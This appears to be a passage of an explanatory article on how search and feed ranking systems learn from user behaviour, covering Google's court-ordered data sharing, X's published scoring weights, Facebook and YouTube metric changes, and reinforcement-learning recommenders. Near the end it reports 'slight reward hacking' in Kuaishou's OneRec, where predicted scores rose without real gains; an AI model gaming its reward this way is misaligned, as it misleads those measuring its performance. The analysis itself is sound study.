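| Click and query data used to train RankEmbed | RankEmbed itself and the raters' scores |
| A list of the pages in its index, with dates of discovery and last visit, a spam score and a device label | Its quality and popularity scores for those pages |
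| | Training data for its Gemini language models, and advertising data |

Competitors will receive the user data at least twice, after Google has applied privacy safeguards. According to the *Memorandum Opinion* that accompanied the judgment (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), a company must meet security standards, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to compete. It must also renew its approval every year. Search engines can qualify, and so can AI companies such as OpenAI, because people now use chatbots to find information.

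Google objected that rivals could use the data to train a language model that mimics its rankings. The court thought this was unlikely to produce a copy, because Google's own expert had examined only whether competitors could improve and had not claimed that they could match Google. Google also argued that sharing the data would discourage both Google and its rivals from innovating. This concern is one reason the court plans to limit the number of disclosures.

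Privacy protection could make the data much less useful. When Google released search data under European rules, its filters removed 99% of the queries. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of DuckDuckGo, testified that this alone made the release "kind of useless". A typical filter drops queries that too few people have typed, because these might identify someone. But small search engines most need help with rare queries, so the strictest filters would remove much of what the remedy is meant to provide.

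The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026. By late May, Google had not yet had to hand over any data because the oversight committee had not settled the licence terms or privacy safeguards, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has since accused the government of demanding more than the court ordered.

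Google has also appealed against the whole ruling. It says it won customers by offering a better product, and it wants AI companies barred from receiving the data even if the ruling stands. In July, the Justice Department and the states defended the decision and asked the appeals court to consider banning payments for default placement (Perlman 2026, *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban*). Google filed its last brief on 19 October (Koenig 2026, *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win*). Both sides have requested a hearing as early as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). If Google wins, it will probably not have to share the data at all.

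### User feedback in AI-written answers

Google now places AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, on some results pages. User feedback could shape them when Google trains the underlying language model, when it adapts that model to search, and when the software selects pages for the model to draw on.

Google testified that it does not use clicks and queries in the initial training of its Gemini models. It said it had considered doing so but decided that the benefit was too small to justify it.

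Much less is known about the second. Google trains a model called MAGIT on "Search data" and uses it to help adapt Gemini to write in the format AI Overviews need. According to the 2025 ruling, the government never explained what kind of data this was, how much Google used, or how much it mattered. The data could include clicks, or only queries and web page text.

The clearer way for user feedback to affect a language model's answers is through the selection of pages. Language models often base their answers on pages that a search system has just retrieved, which is called grounding. The notes of Nayak's call describe a Google product called FastSearch, which can supply such pages to the Gemini app, and present it as proof of RankEmbed's quality. RankEmbed learned from clicks and rater scores, so past users may influence which pages an answer relies on even if the model that writes it was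 not trained on their clicks. The notes mention FastSearch in connection with the Gemini app and Google's cloud service, but not AI Overviews.

The 2024 opinion stated that AI-powered answers do not rely on user data. That finding rested on testimony about generative AI from the head of Neeva, a small search company, and the later evidence suggests it is too simple for Google. It is still unknown whether Google adjusts the wording of its summaries according to what readers do next, such as opening a source, rephrasing the question or leaving. Leaving is especially hard to interpret, because a reader may leave without clicking on anything either because a correct answer satisfied them or because a wrong one misled them.

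## What does a social media feed optimise?

A social media feed has no query to match and no panel of raters like Google's at the centre of its ranking, so its scoring formula mostly determines what counts as a good result. Most companies keep their formulas secret, but X published its weights in 2023, when it was still called Twitter, and a new set on 13 August 2026. In both versions, the core of the score is a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities that a viewer will take particular actions. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the August code, counts about sixty predictions, some with a weight of zero, compared with the fifteen in the notes to the May release.

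### The published weights

*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, lists the August weights, and Social Media Today gives the same figures, rounded. The 2023 weights below appear in a guide by the software vendor PostEverywhere and in *Twitter Thoughts For You* (2026), an essay on using Twitter. A dash means the 2023 list had no separate weight for the action.

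| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | – | 20 |
| Replying | 13.5 | 5 |
| Quoting the post | – | 5 |
| Sending it in a direct message | – | 5 |
| Following the author | – | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −74 | −31.2 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −74 | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −74 | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −369 | −234 |

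In 2023, a single prediction covered blocks, mutes and requests to see less, so the −74 weight applied once for all three. The 2023 list also gave a weight of 75 to a reply that the author would answer.

The 2023 weights soon changed. In the first version, a reply counted as much as 27 reposts, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. The weight of a reply later fell by half, probably when Twitter changed the file soon after releasing it.

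### Same predictions, different order

Suppose the software has to rank two posts for one viewer. Post A is a friendly photo that the viewer may well like. Post B is a provocative opinion that the viewer is more likely to reply to and more likely to report. The probabilities are invented.

| | Like | Reply | Report | Score with 2023 weights | Score with 2026 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.050 + 0.135 − 0.037 = 0.148 | 0.050 + 0.050 − 0.023 = 0.077 |
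| Post B | 4% | 3% | 0.05% | 0.020 + 0.405 − 0.185 = 0.240 | 0.020 + 0.150 − 0.117 = 0.053 |

B ranks higher with the 2023 weights and A ranks higher with the 2026 weights, although the model predicts the same behaviour in both cases. The lower weight for replies causes the switch. The smaller penalty for reports helps B, because B is the post that people report. If X had changed only that penalty, B would have stayed ahead by 0.308 to 0.162.

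The weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports it has received. After the August release, people began to claim that one report cancels 468 likes (234 ÷ 0.5). According to Antipov, X's developers added a note correcting this the next day. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it would hardly affect the order without a large weight. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the post's score gains 0.025 for the possible like and loses about 0.012 for the possible report.

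Actual reports still matter because the model learns from them. According to the comments in X's code, a report mainly affects what the software recommends to people who behave like the person who made it, and it counts for ranking only if that person saw the post in their home feed. A group that shares a link to a post in a chat and reports it together should therefore achieve little through the ranking formula, though it might still get the attention of X's moderators.

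Rare actions need larger weights to affect a post's score as much as common ones, so an action's weight is a poor guide to how much the company values it. A copied link has 40 times the weight of a like, but if people like posts 40 times as often as they copy links, the two predictions add the same amount to an average post's score. According to Twitter's notes on the 2023 weights, engineers first chose them so that each action contributed about equally to the score, then adjusted them to improve the platform's metrics.

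Social Media Today concluded from the August list that brands should aim for shares. This advice is reasonable only if shares are easy enough to get. Raising the chance of a copied link from 0.1% to 0.2% adds 0.02 to the score, no more than raising the chance of a like from 10% to 14%.

### Adjustments after the sum

The August code gives more detail on how X's software changes the scores after the sum. If a post's negative predictions outweigh its positive ones, the software squeezes its score into a narrow band just above zero, below every other post. When one author has several posts in the list, it multiplies the score of each by

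0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ

where k is the number of posts by that author already ranked higher. The first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and none falls below 25%. The cut of a quarter for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow also applies to replies and reposts from accounts the viewer does follow. These multipliers can easily decide a close contest. If post A in the example were its author's second post in the list, its 2026 score would fall from 0.077 to 0.048, and B would come first.

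To help small accounts, the software can also lift one recent post to around the 15th or 16th place if its author has fewer than 1,000 followers and fewer than 1,000 people have seen it. It then rearranges the top posts to separate similar ones, giving up some of the score for variety. Finally, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the software sorts the ranked posts by whether they are safe to show beside an advertisement, and may reorder them so that each ad appears next to suitable posts.

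X gives up some predicted viewer engagement to keep new authors and advertisers. New authors will stop posting if nobody sees their posts, and advertisers will leave if their ads appear next to something vile.

### YouTube: from clicks to watch time

YouTube once recommended videos mainly by how likely people were to click on them. Uploaders responded with misleading titles and thumbnails, and many viewers clicked, saw that the video wasn't what they wanted, and left. In 2012, YouTube began to favour videos that people would watch for longer. Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering at the company, recalled in *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021) that the number of views immediately dropped by 20%. YouTube kept the change because it had decided that views were the wrong measure.

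YouTube later announced that people were watching a billion hours of video a day. Phones and faster connections also increased viewing, so the figure doesn't show how much the new formula contributed.

Watch time is also a flawed measure, because people sometimes spend hours on videos and regret it afterwards. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts the time as "valued" only if they give four or five. Few people answer, so YouTube trains a model on their answers to predict how everyone else would have rated the videos. Goodrow said that YouTube holds back some of the answers from training to check the model's accuracy, but he gave no figures for how much satisfaction had improved. Part of YouTube's system now uses reinforcement learning to take later visits into account as well.

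### Facebook: "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would show people more posts that led to "meaningful social interactions", mainly conversations with friends and family, and fewer videos and news stories from businesses. He justified this with research suggesting that talking to people online is better for well-being than passive scrolling. He also said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

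In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021), Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz report another motive, which they found in leaked company documents. Comments, likes and shares had declined during 2017, and the company feared that people would eventually stop using the site if their friends no longer posted. The two motives are compatible, since more conversation would serve both. Facebook's new formula gave one point for a like, five for a share or an emoji reaction, and thirty for a substantial comment.

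With those weights, a post that starts a quarrel can easily outrank one that people enjoy without commenting. Facebook's own data scientists warned that the change was having unhealthy side effects on political and news content, and political parties in Europe complained to the company. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new formula had shifted its posts from an even split between positive and negative to 80% negative. The party has reasons to blame Facebook for its own tone, but the formula would reward the shift it described.

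The history of the "angry" reaction is the clearest case of a company correcting a single weight. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reconstructed it in *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'* (2021), also from leaked documents. In 2017, Facebook began counting each emoji reaction as five likes, on the theory that people who choose an emoji care more about the post. In 2019, its data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, abuse and low-quality news. Facebook lowered the weight in steps and set it to zero in September 2020. Its researchers then found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were no less active on the site.

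This suggests that Facebook could have made the correction years earlier without hurting even its own measures. Other corrections did seem to involve a trade-off. In 2020, after a similar change for political and health posts, staff proposed to stop boosting posts that the model predicted long chains of people would share. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg would not apply the change widely if it substantially reduced meaningful social interactions. By then, Facebook was using the measure that had shaped the formula to decide which corrections to make to it.

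### X: replies, friends and ragebait

X had a similar problem with replies. In July 2026, the company began to favour posts by mutuals (people who follow each other). Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, said that the software had lacked data on these friendships. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) reported that friends had therefore appeared less often in people's replies, which felt like a "battleground" full of strangers.

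A month later, Bier gave another reason. A study had just linked replies on X to feeds that clashed with users' stated values, and he answered that this was no longer true. He said the reply prediction had been the biggest reason people saw ragebait, or posts written to make them angry (404 Media, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). The model treats an angry reply as a sign that the person wants more of the same. Bier said the July change had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

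The change he called a 15-fold boost for friends' posts makes the reply weight four times as large. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X's code adds 15 to the usual weight of 5 when a mutual writes an original post. If the author of post B in the earlier example were a mutual of the viewer, B would score 0.020 + 0.600 − 0.117 = 0.503 and beat A easily.

The change does not affect the score of an infuriating post by a stranger. The post moves down the feed only if friends have written something the viewer is likely to answer, so the feed may hardly change for a viewer with few mutuals. An argument between friends gets the same boost as a pleasant conversation, because the model predicts whether someone will reply, not the mood of the reply.

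X hasn't published how it measured ragebait, so outsiders can't check Bier's figure. Some informal evidence suggests that the mix of posts changed. *Twitter Thoughts For You* reports that accounts its author followed supplied 27% of the author's feed in April and 37% of the first 300 items after the July change. Other users quoted in the essay were delighted to see their friends again, though a few complained that they now saw nobody else. One person's feed is a tiny sample, and these percentages reflect who wrote the posts, not how angry the posts made anyone.

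### X: "not interested" and bait

X has kept adjusting its weights since August. Mick, in *X AI Algorithm Update*, follows the releases with the help of an AI model and lists five successive weights for a predicted tap on "not interested":

| Time in 2026 | Weight |
|---|---|
| August | −43.2 |
| Late September | −47.52 |
| Mid-October | −52.272 |
| Early November | −53.07 |
| A later release | −55.72 |

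X has not confirmed his reading. If the numbers are right, the first two increases were exactly 10% each, and the last was 5%. It looks as if engineers raised a setting by a round percentage, watched the results, and raised it again.

The ranking depends on the ratios between weights, since doubling all of them would leave the order of the sums unchanged. The penalty for a tap on "not interested" has grown since August, but the weight of a like has also risen, from 0.5 to 0.708. The penalty is now 79 times the weight of a like, down from 86, and 2.8 times the weight of a copied link, up from 2.2, because the weight of a copied link stayed at 20.

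X has also started to label posts written to attract replies, shares or clicks. According to the description Mick quotes, the software ignores a post's predicted replies when ranking the home feed if the post has the reply label. With that label, Post B would lose its largest positive term and score below zero. The code also names a check for posts that ask people to copy the link, the action with the highest weight in August. Mick could not confirm that the labels already affect the ranking, because the last switch is missing from the public code.

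A label of this kind lets X keep assuming that a predicted reply is usually a good sign, except when the author has begged for replies. Lowering the weight of replies for all posts would have been simpler, but would also have penalised posts that start a real discussion.

### X: viewing time

In 2023, the formula did not include a prediction of how long someone would look at a post. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, welcomed the omission in his analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He argued that a feed that rewards involuntary attention will spread trashy posts that people can't help staring at but would never choose to share.

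By August 2026, X had added viewing time to the score, with a weight of 0.004 per predicted second. Taken at face value, ten predicted seconds add 0.04, as much as an 8% chance of a like. The real effect may be different, because the model may rescale its predictions before the software adds them up.

In October, Elon Musk, who owns X, announced two new models. One predicts viewing time more accurately and helps to rank posts. The other helps to choose which posts to rank, favouring those that people will read to the end. These aims can conflict. Suppose that 90% of readers finish a joke that takes five seconds, while only 30% finish a long explanation on which the average reader spends a minute. Selecting for viewing time favours the explanation, while selecting for reading to the end favours the joke. Using both may keep either kind of post from filling the feed.

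Musk presented the models as improvements in prediction and did not mention any measure that had got worse. He shared a chart of "user active seconds", the total time people spend using X, and claimed it was growing exponentially. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* notes that nobody has independently verified the figures and that the chart doesn't establish exponential growth. It is also unclear whether the new models contributed to any increase. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* reports that X has not disclosed how much influence the models have or whether all users already get them. It adds that a heated argument can hold a reader's attention as well as a useful explanation can.

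### What the published code leaves out

PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Musk promised to publish all the code that decides which ordinary posts and advertisements people see on X, and to repeat this every four weeks. The August release went further than earlier ones by including the code that X uses to train its ranking model, along with artificial data and smaller versions of the model that outsiders can run. But *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the release, notes that X left out the live model's trained parameters and the auction that selects advertisements.

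Without the parameters, nobody outside X can calculate the score of a real post. Outsiders can see that a reply counts for 5, but not whose posts the model predicts people will reply to. Narayanan had made the same point about the 2023 release, which withheld the trained models to protect users' privacy. He considered the data far more important than the code, because different programs trained on the same records of behaviour usually act more alike than the same program trained on different records.

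The missing parameters also make it hard to compare the two sets of weights. The worked example kept the predictions fixed, but X replaced its models between 2023 and 2026. If the new model gives higher probabilities for replies than the old one, X would have had to lower the weight to keep the influence of replies the same. The drop from 13.5 to 5 could mean that X values replies less, that it now predicts them differently, or both.

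X also does not publish the results of its A/B tests of new weights. In 2023, the code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. Narayanan pointed out that this did not mean two to four times as many readers. How far a higher score moves a post up depends on the competing posts, and the extra readers' clicks and replies then change later predictions. Only Twitter could know the total effect, and only if it had run a test.

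X has also not said which measure decides these tests. Musk's chart suggests that he pays close attention to total time on the site. If total time is the deciding measure, the tests will tune the feed to increase it, much as the tests at the invented video site tuned that site to increase daily visits.

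## What does reinforcement learning add, and what is it rewarded for?

The scoring formulas at X and Facebook rate a post by how the viewer will probably react to it. They don't count what the viewer does an hour later. Suppose two videos would each hold a viewer's attention for ten minutes, but the viewer would close the app after the first and watch for five minutes on each of the next two pages after the second. A system that predicts only the immediate reaction gives both videos the same score. Reinforcement learning can favour the second because it also counts what the viewer does later.

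### From the next action to a total over time

In reinforcement learning, the system starts from a state, which is all the information it has about the user at that moment, such as viewing history, device and time of day. It takes an action by showing a video or a page of videos. The user's response determines the reward and the next state, in which the system acts again. With one point per minute and a discount γ of 0.9 per page, the first video in the example earns 10 points and the second earns 10 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.81 × 5 = 18.55. Training looks for the policy with the highest average total.

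Much of the ranking that people see every day still uses supervised prediction rather than reinforcement learning. A model learns from logs to predict the user's next action, and a formula combines the predictions. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) calls such systems myopic and says that most recommenders in practical use were of this kind. Five years later, Wu and colleagues found that most deployed systems still combined predictions with a hand-designed formula, and gave Meta, Pinterest and Kuaishou as examples. These companies search automatically for good weights in the formula, but it still adds up short-term predictions.

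Early experiments with reinforcement learning involved only hundreds of items and a few thousand users. The best-documented uses in large live systems are at YouTube and, more recently, Kuaishou. Even there, reinforcement learning usually controls one part of a system that otherwise relies on supervised prediction.

### Learning from what other systems showed

Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, describe one such part of YouTube. It is one of many candidate generators, and a separate model ranks the videos that they supply. For a user in state s, the policy gives each of several million videos a probability π of being recommended. Training goes through the logs and changes the model's parameters in proportion to

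R × ∇ log π(video | s)

The second factor is the direction in which the parameters must move to make that video more likely in that state. R is the discounted total reward that followed the recommendation, so twice the reward contributes twice as large a change in that direction. The average of these products over many recommendations estimates the policy gradient, the direction in which the expected total reward rises fastest. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, making some videos more likely makes others less likely. The algorithm, REINFORCE, dates from 1992.

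At YouTube, a video that the user doesn't click earns no immediate reward. A clicked video earns a reward that reflects "different user activities". The total reward, R, is the sum of these rewards over 4 to 10 hours.

The formula works as it stands only if the logs come from the policy the team is training. A chess program can meet this condition by playing millions of games against itself after each change. YouTube has to wait for real users to respond to its recommendations, because Chen and colleagues considered simulated users too unrealistic. Its logs also arrive hours late and include other recommenders' choices.

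Chen and colleagues demonstrated this problem in a simulation with ten items whose rewards ranged from 1 to 10. The old policy showed the items in reverse proportion, with a weight of 10 for the worst item and 1 for the best. Without a correction, the new policy ends up recommending each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by that weight. The product is 10 for both the best and the worst item, and the products for all ten items add up to 220, so the new policy recommends each of those two items 4.5% of the time.

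The remedy is to multiply each update by π/β, where π is the probability that the new policy recommends the video to this user and β is the probability that the old systems would have. If π is 1 in 100 and β is 1 in 1,000, each logged example counts ten times. This is close to inverse propensity weighting, which divides a click by the chance that the user saw the result. With the correction, the simulated policy learned to choose the best item every time.

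Chen and colleagues did not know β for YouTube because the logs mixed the choices of several recommenders, some outside the team's control. They therefore trained a second output of the network to predict which video the mixture would recommend. They also capped the weight at about 20. When they raised the cap to about 148, people spent 0.52% less time watching, possibly because the policy had learned too much from a few recommendations that happened to turn out well.

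### Filling a whole page

The corrected policy learns to find the single best video, but YouTube shows many at once. In the version that Chen and colleagues analyse, the system fills a page by drawing K times from the policy and removing duplicates. A video's chance of appearing is then

α = 1 − (1 − π)ᴷ

Training should therefore reward changes in α instead of changes in π. By the rules of calculus, this means multiplying each update by the rate at which α grows with π, which is K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹. Chen and colleagues used K = 16, which gives these values:

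| Probability in one draw (π) | Chance of appearing on the page (α) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15% | 13.8 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 3.3 |
| 0.2 | 97% | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 99.998% | 0.0005 |

A good video with a probability of 0.01 gets a strong push upward, because a small increase makes it much more likely to appear. At 0.5, it will almost certainly appear anyway, so the multiplier reduces the push to almost nothing, leaving probability for other good videos. In a second simulation, two of the ten items had rewards of 10 and 9 and the rest had 1. Nearly all the probability went to the first item without the multiplier, but the second got a substantial share with it.

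The derivation assumes that a user engages with at most one video on the page and that a video's value doesn't depend on the others around it. A user who opens three videos about the same football match breaks both assumptions. Chen and colleagues accepted them because there would otherwise be far too many possible pages to handle.

They tested each part of the method on YouTube for several days, adding it to a system that already contained the earlier parts.

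| Change | Time spent watching | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Training on data that includes some randomly sampled recommendations | +0.07% | not reported |
| Adding the weight π/β | no significant change | +0.53% |
| Adding the top-K multiplier | +0.85% | −0.16% |

Weighting by π/β also nearly tripled the share of recommendations from outside the most-recommended videos. This suggests the uncorrected system kept recommending some videos largely because it had recommended them before.

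The reward was the same for both groups in every test, so the results show how well each algorithm optimised it, not whether it was a good reward. Chen and colleagues took the 0.53% rise in videos viewed as a sign of more enjoyment. But people watched more videos in about the same time, so they spent less time on each on average and may have abandoned more of them. The top-K multiplier then reduced the number of videos viewed, but the team counted this change as an improvement because watching time had risen.

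### Valuing a page by what comes next

Ie and colleagues took a different approach with SlateQ, which estimates the long-term value of a list of recommendations, or slate. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten videos from a hundred, even ignoring their order, so a system can't learn a separate value for each list. SlateQ assumes that the user picks at most one video and that only this choice affects what follows. The value of the list is then a sum over its videos:

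value of list = sum of P(click on video) × Q(video)

Q is the engagement expected from a video once the user clicks it, including later engagement. Suppose a comedy clip has a 30% chance of a click, holds viewers for 4 minutes and leads to 6 more minutes later, so its Q is 10 minutes. The first part of a documentary series has a 20% chance of a click, holds viewers for 3 minutes and leads to 27 more later, so its Q is 30 minutes. The clip has the higher expected viewing time if only immediate viewing counts (0.30 × 4 = 1.2 minutes against 0.20 × 3 = 0.6), but the documentary does once later viewing is included (0.20 × 30 = 6 minutes against 0.30 × 10 = 3). A page with both is worth 6 + 3 = 9 minutes.

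To estimate Q, the training program adds the engagement with the clicked video to the estimated value of the next page, which it calculates with the same formula. It can therefore learn from pairs of consecutive visits without waiting weeks to see everything a user does. The discount depends on the time between visits. If the designers set it at 0.9 per day, an hour watched a week later counts for 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, of an hour watched now.

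Ie and colleagues tested SlateQ in the ranking model for YouTube's homepage for three weeks. They replaced the prediction of immediate engagement with Q, a prediction of long-term engagement, and kept the other predictions, the network's design and its inputs. Sessions in the test group had significantly more engagement time than those in the control group. Because so much stayed the same, the gain very probably came from looking further ahead. But they measured success by engagement, which was also the reward.

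### Adding survey answers to the reward

In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues at Google (2021) set out to change the reward itself. They analysed more than two million cases in which users of a commercial platform had rated an item from one to five. People who gave higher ratings had typically finished more of the item, but people who had finished the same share often gave very different ratings. Knowing how long someone had spent on an item was also less useful for predicting their rating than knowing which item it was.

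Only about 2% of users answer these surveys, and only one in thousands of recorded engagements comes with a rating. The team therefore trained a network to predict, for every item a user consumed, the probability of a rating of four or five. The new reward is

reward = engagement × predicted satisfaction

Multiplying by the probability reduced unsatisfying engagement but didn't significantly increase the satisfying kind. A stricter rule, which also set the reward to zero whenever the probability was below 0.75, worked better. Above that threshold, a long video can still earn more than a short one that viewers are more likely to rate highly. If engagement is measured in minutes, a five-minute video with a probability of 0.95 earns 4.75 points. An hour-long video earns nothing at a probability of 0.70, but 48 points at 0.80.

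Most ratings were high, perhaps because people prefer to answer surveys about things they enjoyed. A model could do well on such data by predicting that everyone is satisfied. Christakopoulou and colleagues therefore gave low ratings three to five times as much weight in training, then adjusted the predictions to match the real proportions.

They tested the new reward in a candidate generator for more than a month, comparing it with a version rewarded only for engagement. Satisfied engagement rose by 0.23% and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%. Both figures rely on ratings predicted by a separate model, because real answers were too rare to be the main measure. A system will tend to improve a measure that resembles its reward, so these results alone are weak evidence of happier users.

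Other results don't have this problem. Five-star answers rose by 0.48% and one- and two-star answers fell by 1.89%, although there were few answers. Likes rose by 0.53%, dislikes fell by 1.11%, and dismissals, in which users reject a recommendation, fell by 3.03%. The satisfaction model was not trained on any of these three actions. The changes are small, but all are improvements, which suggests that the predicted ratings capture something about what users like.

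### Learning the ranking formula

Wu and colleagues later gave YouTube's ranking stage a similar reward, which they call "user satisfaction on watches". Their Learned Ranking Function learns how to combine the usual predictions of clicks and watch time into a score. It needs only about 10,000 parameters because larger models make those predictions.

A viewer who leaves a page without clicking may come back through the homepage or a search. The function therefore estimates how much more reward will follow if the viewer clicks a video than if they leave the page. Wu and colleagues call this difference lift. They also assume that viewers look through the list from the top and, at each video, click, leave or move on. The best order then comes from sorting the videos by

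P(click) ÷ (P(click) + P(leave)) × lift

Suppose 10% of the viewers who look at video A click it, 10% leave, and the lift is 4. Its score is 10/(10 + 10) × 4 = 2. For video B, 5% click, 1% leave, and the lift is 3, so its score is 5/(5 + 1) × 3 = 2.5. B goes first, although A gets twice as many clicks, because a tenth of the viewers would leave at A before reaching B.

YouTube first used the function to recommend videos beside or below the one a viewer is watching. A simple version raised the measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21% (95% confidence interval 0.04% to 0.38%) compared with a hand-designed formula tuned by automatic search. Allowing for viewers who leave added another 0.66%. YouTube later extended the function to its homepage and to Shorts, its feed of short videos.

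In another test, Wu and colleagues removed the value of leaving from the calculation. Satisfaction credited to recommendations on the watch page rose by 0.2%, but the overall measure fell by 0.46%, so a team that judged the page only by its own results would have kept the worse version. The recommendations had apparently drawn viewing away from other parts of YouTube, where it would have been more satisfying.

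The function also has secondary objectives, which Wu and colleagues don't name. YouTube's method maximises the main reward while keeping the secondary objectives above set minimums, and it adjusts their weights automatically. The same change to the model's design shifted one secondary objective by 13.15% before YouTube introduced this method and by 1.46% afterwards. Reinforcement learning thus automated some of the weight adjustment, but people still chose the objectives and the minimums.

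### Kuaishou: generating videos that score well

OneRec, which replaced separate retrieval and ranking models at Kuaishou, generates recommendations much as a language model generates words. Each video has a code of three numbers, from general to specific, and the model produces a code one number at a time. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the first version in *OneRec* and trained a reward model to judge its output. According to *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025), OneRec learned from pairs of better and worse recommendations, and total watch time rose by 1.68%.

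The *OneRec Technical Report* explains that a model that only learns to predict which videos appeared in Kuaishou's logs will imitate the old system that chose them. OneRec therefore also generates 512 videos for each of a random 1% of users, and the reward model scores them. Training raises the probability of videos that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. Reinforcement learning lets OneRec try videos that the old system wouldn't have shown, but it doesn't make OneRec plan further ahead, because the reward is for the video itself and includes nothing from later pages.

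The score, called P-Score, comes from a network that learns from clicks, viewing, likes and other actions. The network can combine these actions differently for each user, which a fixed formula can't do. But Kuaishou's engineers still have to decide how much weight each action, such as a like, gets when they train the network.

For some experiments, the engineers used a simpler reward, the predicted probability that a user would view a video. When the model generated 128 candidates per request, watch time was 5.22% higher than under Kuaishou's traditional system, but people viewed 15.06% fewer videos. Reinforcement learning accounted for only a small part of that drop, since the same model without it reduced videos viewed by 12.75%. The engineers concluded that longer viewing doesn't necessarily mean better recommendations.

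The same reward also led to what the report calls "slight reward hacking", in which a system raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward, without a matching improvement in the real result. When OneRec learned from its own latest output instead of an older model's, the predicted viewing probability rose by 5.61%. Watch time rose by only 0.79% and time in the app by 0.04%, which is below the 0.1% Kuaishou considers significant.

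With P-Score as the reward, reinforcement learning raised time in the main app by 0.26% and videos viewed by 0.17%. In a separate one-week test, the trained OneRec model matched the traditional system on time in the app but got 2% fewer likes and 1.56% fewer comments. When the reward model also picked the best of the generated videos before users saw them, time in the app rose by 0.54%, likes by 2.43% and comments by 5.27%. Much of OneRec's advantage in that test therefore came from this final selection step.

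Kuaishou could also add its own interests to the reward. Without filtering, OneRec showed more clips from content farms, which mass-produce videos from other people's material. The engineers lowered the reward for these clips once their share exceeded a chosen limit. The clips then appeared 9.59% less often, while watch time and time in the app stayed stable.

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) gives possible reward hacking as one reason to stop relying only on a reward model. OneRec-V2 also learns from how real users respond to its recommendations. It adjusts watch time for the length of the video, since an adequate long video could otherwise get a higher reward than an excellent short one. Together with a more efficient network, these changes increased time spent in Kuaishou's main app by 0.467% and in its lighter app by 0.741%, compared with the first version of OneRec.

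### How much of the reward is long-term satisfaction?

Chen et al., Christakopoulou et al. and Wu et al. all say they aim for users' long-term satisfaction. The table compares what each published reward contains with the main measure of success.

| System | What earns a reward | Survey answers in the reward | Main measure in live tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, REINFORCE | User activity after a click, added up over 4–10 hours | None mentioned | Time spent watching |
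| YouTube, SlateQ | Engagement now and on later visits, up to a limit of some days | None mentioned | Engagement time |
| Google, survey-based reward | Engagement × predicted satisfaction | Predicted from the few who answer | Engagement that a model predicts to be satisfying |
| YouTube, Learned Ranking Function | "User satisfaction on watches", with minimums for other objectives | Probably predicted, as in the row above | A similar measure, added up over time |
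| Kuaishou, OneRec | A learned mix of clicks, viewing, likes and other actions | None mentioned | Time in the app |
| Kuaishou, OneRec-V2 | Includes watch time adjusted for video length | None mentioned | Time in the app |

Engagement is part of every reward in the table, and four of the six show no sign that anyone asked users for their opinion. Chen and colleagues treat clicks and watch time as indicators of satisfaction, so their reward matches their stated aim only if that assumption holds. None of the descriptions mentions a separate reward for return visits, though SlateQ counts them indirectly, through the engagement they bring. Kuaishou measured continued use over seven days, which rose by 0.05% in the main app, but used this to evaluate OneRec, not to train it.

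"Long-term" reward can also cover very little time. If someone watches until three in the morning and regrets it at breakfast, the REINFORCE system may have received nearly all of its reward before they fell asleep. The surveys don't capture this regret, because they ask about single, recently watched items. A viewer might honestly give five stars to each of thirty videos and still regret staying up to watch them.

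The survey-based reward can most justifiably be called a measure of "satisfaction", because real ratings improved along with the predicted ones. But for almost every video watched, that reward uses predicted satisfaction, based on answers from the small minority of users who respond to surveys. If people who ignore surveys have different tastes from those who answer them, collecting more answers from the same kind of people won't correct the resulting error.

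Christakopoulou and colleagues give practical reasons for using proxies. Asking about every item would annoy people who came to watch something. They prefer surveys to likes and dislikes as a sign of satisfaction because most people never press those buttons, but surveys alone provide far too little data to train a policy that chooses among millions of items. They couldn't use their best satisfaction model in the reward because it was too complicated to connect and couldn't supply fresh predictions quickly enough.

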